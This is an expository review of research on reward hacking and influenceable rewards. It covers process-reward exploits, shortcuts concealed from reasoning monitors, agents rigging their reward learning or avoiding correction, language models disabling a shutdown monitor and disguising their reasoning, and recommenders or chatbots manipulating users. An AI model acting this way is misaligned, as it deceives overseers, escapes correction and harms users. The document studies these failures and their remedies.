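Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. Suppose a correct solution has three steps, scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. A padded version adds six harmless restatements of the problem, each scored 0.9. A third answer says only "Thank you", which the reward model scores at 0.95.

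| Answer | Sum of scores | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Correct solution with padding | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| "Thank you" | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Padding more than triples the sum but leaves the minimum at 0.4, because an extra step can lower a minimum but never raise it. But removing a weak step can raise the minimum, so using it as the reward favours answers that leave out everything difficult. In this example, the polite phrase earns the lowest reward under the sum and the highest under the minimum.

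In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation. They multiplied each score by a weight that is larger for low scores and then added the results:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, only the lowest score counts. At their setting of $T = 0.1$, the correct solution in the example totals 0.41 and the padded version totals 0.43, so padding still raises the total slightly.

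The approximation also changed the credit for the nine-step answer from which the model had learned to prepare without solving the problem. With $T = 1$, all nine steps, including the preparatory ones, got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the lowest.

Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps with this method. Using process rewards alone, Cheng and colleagues raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 39.5 to 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 they got from checking final answers. On one benchmark, process rewards reached the same accuracy as final-answer checking in about 30% as many steps. At step 270, however, the model began to give empty or irrelevant answers, as the example would predict.

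They then added a final-answer reward on a tenth of the training problems. This run remained stable and averaged 53.3, five points higher than training on final answers alone. But 4.5 of those points came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 compared with 60.0. The averages also come from the best checkpoint of each run. The evidence that a few answer checks prevent collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence for a large gain in ability.

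### Fading, gating and penalties

Fading out the process reward works when that reward is useful early and harmful later, as it was in the video-editing runs. The designer also needs an outcome reward they can trust for the rest of training, and has to choose a good time to start fading. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after watching the fixed version fail, and another task could need a different window. Some of the excess behaviour remained after fading, with the agent still making almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only version and running out of budget in 6.2% of attempts.

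Gating gives the process reward only when the final result is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues used

$$R = \begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output format is invalid,}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong,}\\ 1+\lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is correct,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critiques match well enough and 0 otherwise. Good-looking critiques can no longer compensate for a wrong choice. In the example with three answers, a gate would also remove the reward for "Thank you", and combining the gate with the minimum would remove the reward for padding too.

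Gating improved scores only slightly. The gated judge averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 62.8% without the gate and 61.6% with no process reward. (The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the gated judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) Without the gate, critique quality stopped improving or declined late in training.

A gate does not prevent exploits within successful attempts. A judge that makes the right choice can still earn the bonus by repeating a critique, and Wang, Wang and colleagues do not say whether the gate was active when they saw this. Gating also withholds the process reward when every attempt fails, which is when VeriGate found step scores most useful.

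Penalties for repetition are the weakest of these remedies, because they depend on recognising the repetition. Zhao and colleagues' judge could penalise an agent for running the same command three turns in a row with the same output, but redundant tool calls increased anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues instructed the model comparing critiques to check first for repeated arguments. This addresses a known loophole, but they don't report measuring how well it worked.

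Cheng and colleagues tested a penalty for repetition. In a run with doubled process rewards and a final-answer check, long and highly repetitive answers began to pass the check at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Treating these answers as wrong did little to help, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. Giving process rewards only to answers that passed the check would not have stopped this collapse either, because the repetitive answers had passed.

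Penalising a model's written reasoning also risks teaching it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

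Although the model discussed shortcuts less, signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the result gives designers who want to monitor a model through its written reasoning a reason to keep that reasoning out of the reward. In Zhao and colleagues' video-editing study, the process judge saw the agent's actions and tool results but not its private reasoning.

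## When the agent can influence which reward function it is judged by

In most of these experiments, the designer fixed the reward function and the model could only exploit it. A system that keeps learning from people while it works can also influence the reward function. If a household robot asks its owners what to do, its reward function depends on whether it asks and whom. Its history then includes both the behaviour to be rewarded and the evidence used to decide what to reward.

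The designer therefore has to decide which reward function to apply. They could score each prefix of the history by the reward function that looks right at that point, or score the whole history by the one that looks right at the end. The two totals are the same if the reward function is fixed, but if the agent can influence it, the two methods reward very different behaviour.

### A robot with two levers

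Stuart Armstrong illustrates the difference with a robot that can cook or wash. It starts in the middle of a small building, with two uncooked pizzas in the room to the north and a patch of mud in the room to the south. The robot completes all the work in a room by entering it. A lever one square to the west sets its task to washing, and a lever two squares to the east sets it to cooking. The lever the robot reached most recently determines its task, and until it reaches one, each task has a probability of 1/2.

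The cooking reward function gives 1/2 for each pizza, and the washing function gives 1/2 for the mud. Both subtract 1/20 for every turn the robot stays active. The robot ends the episode by walking into a wall, and neither function subtracts anything for that last turn.

Write $P(R\mid h)$ for the probability that $R$ is the right reward function, given the history $h$. Scoring by the final standard gives a complete history

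$$\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)\,\big[R(h_1)+\dots+R(h_n)\big],$$

while scoring each prefix by the standard of the moment gives it

$$\sum_R \big[P(R\mid h_1)\,R(h_1)+\dots+P(R\mid h_n)\,R(h_n)\big].$$

Under the final standard, the best plan is to cook, return to the middle, walk east to the cooking lever and stop. The pizzas earn 1 and the four turns subtract 4/20, for a total of 0.8. Pulling the lever first would take an extra turn. Stopping right after cooking would score only 0.45, because half the probability would still be on washing.

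The robot uses three turns to make the reward function match the work it has already done, but it would do better under either reward function by stopping at once. If cooking is the right task, it would earn 0.95 instead of 0.8, and if washing is, it would lose 0.05 instead of 0.2.

When each step is judged by the reward function in force at that moment, the robot influences its reward function even more. It pulls the cooking lever and cooks, then pulls the washing lever and washes. It collects both rewards and loses 1/20 for each of its nine turns, for a total of $1 + 1/2 - 9/20 = 1.05$. A robot that ignored the levers could do the same housework in three turns.

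### Plans the robot would abandon

A designer might try to avoid this by changing the formula to count only future rewards, while still judging them by the final standard. An ordinary reinforcement learner can ignore rewards it has already collected, because nothing it does will change them.

At the start, the best plan is the same as before and worth 0.8. But once the robot has cooked and returned to the middle, pulling the cooking lever would only raise the value of a past reward, which no longer counts, so the robot turns to washing instead. If it washes first, it then has no reason to pull the levers, and the whole episode is worth 0.6 by the measure it started with. If it pulls the washing lever first, the episode is worth 0.25.

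A robot that foresees this can restrict its later choices. It washes the mud first, so that washing can't distract it later, then pulls the cooking lever and cooks. This earns 0.65, which is less than the original plan would earn but more than the robot would get by starting that plan and then deviating from it.

Another formula evaluates all rewards using the probabilities the robot holds when it makes a decision. Suppose the levers are in the rooms with the pizzas and the mud, so that entering a room also sets the task. At the start, with both tasks equally likely, the robot plans to cook and then wash, a plan worth 0.6. Once it has cooked, cooking is its only task, so it stops. Cooking and then stopping is worth 0.45 by the probabilities it planned with, but 0.95 by its new ones.

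Both formulas are inconsistent over time, since the robot plans one thing and later prefers another. Scoring the entire history by the final standard avoids this inconsistency but still rewards the robot for pulling levers. The remaining option is to change how the robot learns its standard.

### Asking the mother or the father

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish learning a standard from choosing one with the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is easier, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1.

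Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions, since 9 is more than 1. It would then be accepting a loss under both functions in order to be judged by the easier one.

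This learning process is riggable, because the child can steer its expected result. To state this exactly, let

$$e(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)\,R$$

be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end. A process is unriggable if, from every prefix, the expected value of $e(h_n)$ is the same for every policy.

Now suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on what. Asking either one reveals a fact that was settled before the child acted. This process is uninfluenceable. There is a rule $P(R\mid\mu)$ that says which reward function is right in each possible environment $\mu$, and the child's probabilities depend only on which environment it thinks it is in:

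$$P(R\mid h_n)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n).$$

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. Averaging over the complete histories that can follow a prefix $h_m$ under a policy $\pi$ gives

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi)\,P(R\mid h_n)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi)\,P(\mu\mid h_n)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_m).$$

The last step holds because the average of the child's later beliefs about the environment equals its current belief. The result does not contain $\pi$, so no policy changes the expected reward function.

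An unriggable process also makes the two ways of scoring agree in expectation. Suppose the robot has no levers and can ask its owner, who is equally likely to want cooking or washing. If the robot cooks before asking, the pizzas are worth either 1 or 0 under the final standard, with an average of 0.5. They are also worth 0.5 under the standard that applies when the robot cooks. Because the two match on average, the designer can use algorithms that need a reward at every step. If the robot does have levers, nobody knows what the cooking was worth until it has finished pulling them.

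### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent's answer, "banker" or "doctor", is an independent coin flip. The probability of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right answer depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world settles it.

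In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, this does serious damage. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip decides whether it plays white or black. Normally it is rewarded if its own side wins, but before the flip it can swap the reward functions so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, the probability that it will be rewarded for a white win is 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swap leaves the average reward function unchanged but changes which reward function goes with which side.

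Still, Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that an optimal agent chooses such a policy.

They also proved a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards and the same best behaviour, although the counterpart's reward functions may look strange. In the example of the parents who answer at random, let $R_B$ and $R_D$ be the banker and doctor reward functions. In the counterpart, the correct function is $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ if both parents would say "banker", the same expression with $R_B$ and $R_D$ swapped if both would say "doctor", and an equal mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ if they would disagree. A child who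 hears "banker" from one parent considers agreement and disagreement equally likely, and the average of the functions for those two cases is exactly $R_B$.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that the counterpart stays stable when the agent gets extra information. If the child learns that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the original process becomes riggable, but the counterpart still gives an equal mixture of the two whichever parent the child asks.

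The converse is less reassuring than it sounds, because the counterpart has the same optimal behaviour, including losing at chess on purpose. An uninfluenceable standard can also be a bad one. For example, "Find out what the owner wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable if the owner's wishes are already fixed.

### Pointless questions and avoided questions

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. Money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent asks determines its reward function. If it asks neither, it averages the two functions.

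The researchers compared this agent with one judged by what the mother would say, whether or not it visits her. They treated her answer as correct, which gives the "true value" in the table. Both agents learned from repeated attempts and knew how likely each pair of answers was.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own measure | True value | Other agent's value |
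|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers at random | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both give the same random answer | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent knows what the mother will say but visits her anyway, because only her spoken answer changes its reward function. The four extra turns reduce its reward by 0.4.

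In the second case, the agent avoids asking because it knows the answer would be unwelcome. While it remains officially uncertain, the money counts for half of 10. This is the most worrying result in the table, because an observer would see only that the agent never asked for instructions and would not see any manipulation.

When each parent answers at random, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. If the parents disagree, the agent collects the wrong object and earns -0.3. The process is unriggable here, but it doesn't ensure that the agent asks the right person.

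### The answer someone would have given

The other agent in the table uses a counterfactual remedy, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, if a designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope within the next hour, the agent can write its own. If the designer instead tells it to maximise the reward function someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, writing in the envelope doesn't change the agent's reward function.

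More generally, the designer picks a fixed default policy $\pi_0$. In each possible environment, the right reward function is the one the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n).$$

In the grid, the mother's answer was the correct one because the default policy was to walk to her. The experiment therefore shows how the incentives change but does not test whether that default was a good choice.

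*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gives an example in which the choice of default policy matters. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults and later sell drinks to people wearing them. If it earns reward for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. With "always check identification" as the default policy, the drinks reward depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked their identification. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults.

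The drawback is that the actual wristband no longer determines the reward. If a manager removed a drunk customer's wristband, the robot could still have an incentive to serve that customer, because the customer would still have received a wristband after a check. The remedy stops the robot from manipulating the event, but also stops people from using the event to control the robot.

*‘Indifference’ methods* describes another method for cases where people need that control. Human staff check a random 1% of customers, and the drinks reward counts only for those customers. The robot is rewarded for serving if the check finds valid identification and for refusing if it does not. It cannot change a customer's age or the chance of a check, so extra wristbands bring it no reward. Because the reward is given so rarely, the robot may need many customers to learn from.

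A counterfactual agent also has to predict events that never happen. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues argue in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that it can learn to do so if the process behind the reward function works the same way in the real and the hypothetical world. They warn that the agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. It may also seek information about the hypothetical answer by undesirable means, such as interrogating the user.

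A more direct alternative is to treat everything the user says as evidence about a fixed intended reward function. The agent cannot change that function, but the designer has to specify how the user's words relate to it. If the designer specifies this relationship incorrectly, the agent can dismiss a valid correction as uninformative or trust feedback that it has corrupted.

A more basic conflict, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, is that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Making it uninfluenceable requires settling much of the standard in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

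### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues also examine a proposal they credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent evaluates possible futures with the reward function it has now. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function running at time $t$, and $S_t$ the state of the world. An ordinary agent choosing an action at time $k$ maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

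while an agent with current-reward-function optimisation maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Changing $\Theta$ at a later time no longer raises the score directly. In the website example, if the timing program is the agent's reward function, the agent would judge the effects of editing it by the unedited version. The edit would not make the site faster, so it would earn no reward. In the building with separate levers, the robot would cook, wash and stop, without touching either lever.

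This formula made the robot change its mind when the levers were in the rooms. How an agent responds to changes to its reward function depends on whether it takes them into account when planning. Everitt and colleagues compare the possible approaches in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects this, and stepping on either of two special tiles switches the reward for rocks or diamonds between -1 and +1.

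| Design | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Sets both rewards to +1 and gathers everything |
| Current reward function, anticipating later changes | Leaves the tiles alone and avoids the user |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Leaves the tiles alone and neither seeks nor avoids the user |
| Uninfluenceable learning with a trusted user | Visits the user, then gathers diamonds |

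An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function predicts that it would stop gathering rocks once corrected. Its current function rates that outcome lower, so the agent avoids the user. An agent that ignores such changes plans as though its current function will also govern its later actions, so it has no incentive to avoid the correction or to seek it.

This indifference also causes problems. An agent that cares only about its present objective might push the diamonds somewhere it cannot retrieve them, and then receive an instruction to gather them. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. They found that self-modification is harmless for an agent that uses its current function to evaluate futures, including its own later behaviour. An agent that ignores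 the effects of self-modification may change itself out of indifference.

The choice of learning algorithm may determine whether an agent anticipates changes to its reward function or ignores them. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, anticipate such changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may ignore them. A designer could therefore unintentionally create an agent that resists correction.

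The guarantees also require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that it score the state of the world rather than itself. The first condition fails if, for example, people can read the reward function, because the agent may then gain by changing it to look more cooperative. For agents that anticipate changes to their reward function, the function must also carry no information about how the world works.

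Even when these conditions hold, an agent trained with current-reward-function optimisation can feed false inputs to an unchanged reward function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. They propose basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw sensor reading. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

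### Screening experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a practical version of the idea. Before learning from a surprising reward, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses its current reward model and value estimates to score how each copy would behave, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

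If the agent's estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience can make the resulting copy at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the copy without it. The agent can overrate the copy with the experience by up to $\varepsilon$ and underrate the copy without it by up to $\varepsilon$.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grids and three simulated robot tasks. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raised the observed reward for a rock from -1 to +10. Ordinary agents learned to exploit such flaws, while the screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

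The copies need enough training for their behaviour to diverge. When the researchers compared the agent before and after a single update, they did not reliably catch the exploit, because the agent's estimates had already begun to favour it by the time the behaviour changed. The shift was visible over a longer stretch of training.

Much of the protection came from the initial reward model, which the agent learned from data without exploits. In five of the seven tasks, freezing that model and removing the screen worked as well as training on the true reward. Screening mattered where the model contained errors. Without initial training, the screened agent did no better than an ordinary one.

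The same mechanism could block a correction. If the initial data taught the agent to prefer rocks, it might reject experience that would teach it to gather diamonds, because it can only use its current estimates to tell a correction from an exploit. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

### Making correction acceptable

Rewarding an agent for accepting correction can create a new incentive to manipulate. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent first detours to press a button that prevents requests. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests.

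*'Indifference' methods* proposes removing both incentives by compensating the agent exactly. Suppose the agent expects future reward of 8 under its old reward function and 3 under the new one. It receives an extra reward of 5 when the change happens, so it has no reason to prevent the change or bring it about. But the agent also expects to lose nothing by deleting the compensation mechanism, so it has no reason to preserve it.

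Hudson instead lets the agent refuse corrections at no cost, and then rewards it as though it had refused even when it accepts. Let $a_0$ be an action combined with refusal and $a_1$ the same action combined with acceptance. The new rewards are

$$R_C(s,a_0)=Q(s,a_0)\quad\text{and}\quad R_C(s,a_1)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta,$$

where $Q(s,a_0)$ is the expected return under the original goal if the agent refuses, and $\delta$ is a small bonus. The algorithm credits each action only with this immediate reward.

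Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses a request and 6 if it accepts, because it might then have to shut down. Suppose also that the detour to the button is worth 9. Under the original goal, the agent does best by taking the direct route and refusing. After the transformation, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses and $10+\delta$ if it accepts, while the detour is worth at most $9+\delta$. The agent therefore takes the direct route and accepts any request.

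In one grid experiment, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while agents trained with the alternatives almost never did. In a second experiment, an agent given a large reward for accepting updates did about as well as the transformed agent, although it sometimes went out of its way to trigger updates.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to do so. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time under the original goal and 1.0% under the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The change made the models accept oversight but did not make them honest about the task, since they still tried to exploit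 the tests in about 92% of cases.

These models followed a written description of the goal, and nobody had trained them on the transformed reward. The grid experiments did train agents on it, but in much simpler settings. The method also relies on accurate predictions of what each action would be worth if the agent refused correction, and it doesn't discourage the agent from blocking a correction when doing so loses it no reward.

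## When the person's preferences change during the episode

The robot with levers could change which reward function applied to it, but its owners stayed the same. An assistant that talks to someone for months can also change that person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

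Uninfluenceable learning treats the right reward function as a fact that the agent cannot change. In Alice's case there may be no such fact, because she really did want different things at different times. The designer has to choose the time at which Alice's judgement counts.

### Whose view counts

Carroll and colleagues write $\theta_t$ for the person's cognitive state at step $t$, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they rate the system's behaviour. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function. Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the value it gives to step $t$, which depends on the system's action and on the state of the world before and after it. An action can change both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state. In an episode of $H$ steps, the designer can choose between these objectives, among others:

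| Objective | What the system maximises (in expectation) | Similar training in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $r_0(\theta_0)+r_1(\theta_1)+\dots+r_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1})$ | A recommender that adds up clicks as they happen |
| Initial reward | $r_0(\theta_0)+r_1(\theta_0)+\dots+r_{H-1}(\theta_0)$ | A reward model learned from the user once, then fixed |
| Final reward | $r_0(\theta_H)+r_1(\theta_H)+\dots+r_{H-1}(\theta_H)$ | People rating a whole conversation when it is over |
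| Myopic reward | $r_t(\theta_t)$, separately at each step | A recommender that picks each item for its immediate click |

Real-time reward scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, and final reward scores the whole history by the person's preferences at the end. These are the same two methods that led the robot to pull its levers.

Carroll and colleagues compare four more objectives. Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the views the person would probably have held by then if the system had done nothing. Constrained real-time reward uses the person's current views, but allows only policies that let those views develop as they would have without the system. Privileged reward uses one chosen reward function throughout, such as that of a better-informed version of the person. ParetoUD allows only policies that the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing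 nothing, in every cognitive state they could reach. From these, it picks a policy for which no allowed alternative would be rated higher in some of those states and lower in none.

### Making a conspiracy theorist

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original views. The original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at -100, and the converted Bob rates it at +100. Suppose for simplicity that leaving him alone is worth 0. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the totals are:

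| Length of episode | Bob's current view | Bob's final view | Bob's initial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | -100 | 100 | -100 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 200 | -200 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 300 | -300 |

If Bob's current preferences score each step, the first step gives a reward of -100 and each later one gives 100, so the total is $100(H-2)$ and influencing him has a positive total from the third step. If his final preferences score every step, the total is positive from the first step, because the action changes Bob's preferences before he scores it. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles scoring by final preferences, since people judge a response after reading it. A response can then score higher by flattering its reader or sounding authoritative.

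A myopic system leaves the original Bob alone, because it counts the loss of 100 but not the later gains. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, however, it keeps feeding him theories, because they earn 100 immediately.

Scoring by the initial view also protects Bob if he starts out with his original views, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. If he happened to recover, the system would convert him back against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more of the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related problem for whole populations, where systems that hold people strongly to their past preferences become more misaligned as circumstances change.

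### The unhappy poet

The initial view can also favour changing someone who would otherwise have stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

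If the assistant maximises reward as judged by Derek's initial view, it gets him to write poetry and keeps encouraging him forever. The new Derek rates this life at -10 per step, but the assistant would do the same even if he rated it at -1,000, because his new view isn't counted in the total. With the standard fixed in advance, the assistant gains nothing by changing how Derek judges it, though it can still gain by putting him in a situation that changes him.

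Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. Under real-time reward, the assistant turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it leaves Derek alone. Carroll and colleagues label the outcome for the poet undesirable but acknowledge this is a value judgement. Some people choose a vocation knowing that it will make them unhappy, and a friend who helped them might be doing them a service.

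### Why long horizons can favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward in a simple setting. The person has two possible views, a particular action permanently changes the first into the second, and everything that happens is predictable. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, and the horizon is long enough, then every optimal policy changes the person's view.

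Changing a person's preferences can increase the system's total reward because the system loses reward once and gains more at every later step. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward and then adds 2 per step, the system breaks even after 500 steps. The theorem describes optimal policies, so it does not show that training will produce such a policy.

Real-time reward also assumes that ratings from different versions of a person are on the same scale. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the altered person rates these at 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns $0+20+25=45$. The system therefore influences the person against the wishes of both versions, only because the altered one rates both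 options higher.

### When the short horizon does the harm

Clickbait shows the opposite pattern. Suppose a trusting reader rates an ordinary article at 2 and clickbait at 3, but is so disillusioned by clickbait that they rate the next item at 0. These numbers are invented, but the example from Carroll and colleagues works the same way. A system that counts the reward from only one step chooses clickbait, which earns 3 instead of 2. A system that counts two steps starts with an ordinary article, because two ordinary articles earn 4 and clickbait followed by anything earns 3. It may still use clickbait on the last step of an episode, when there is no later rating to lower.

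Scoring by the reader's initial view does not help here either, because a reader who has not yet been disappointed always rates clickbait highly. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and cite a 2019 talk as evidence that this worked.

A longer horizon reveals a harm only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. It helped in this case because the disillusioned reader gives lower ratings. Bob never lowers his ratings after his conversion, so counting more of them only makes the conversion look better.

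No single horizon works against every kind of influence. A recommender with a longer horizon might stop using clickbait and instead learn to make its users addicted, which takes many steps. In one contrived example, influence increases reward only when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon or brings reward only after it. It still allows influence that brings reward immediately, and it leaves delayed harms out of the evaluation. Whether shortening the horizon reduces manipulation overall therefore depends on which kinds of influence are available and how the person will rate the results.

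### Systems that are less short-sighted than they look

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should therefore never learn to cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

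Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this outer loop, learners often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations. Those that had cooperated earlier scored higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them, even though their own updates ignored future reward. The researchers describe the incentive to cooperate as hidden under ordinary training and revealed by the outer loop.

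Even without an outer loop, Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so Q-learning can wrongly attribute the previous move's benefit to the current one.

In a toy news recommender with simulated readers, the outer loop made click predictions more accurate and also made readers' interests change faster and more. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the recommender.

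A system's horizon can also become longer because of what it predicts. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose each video for its predicted effect on the watch time of the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The system chooses one video at a time, but its prediction includes the watch time from later recommendations. If the company keeps retraining the system on data from its latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly.

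### Experiments with simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a Q-learning recommender on political content. It consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new opinions would succeed more often.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one. The long-horizon recommender drove simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, which the researchers used to approximate having no recommender, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way. The researchers then penalised a recommender for moving users' preferences away from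 this "natural" path. On their measure, which combines engagement with the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat assistant on approval from simulated users. In conversations that resembled therapy, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to give it because those users rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from background details and behaved appropriately with the rest.

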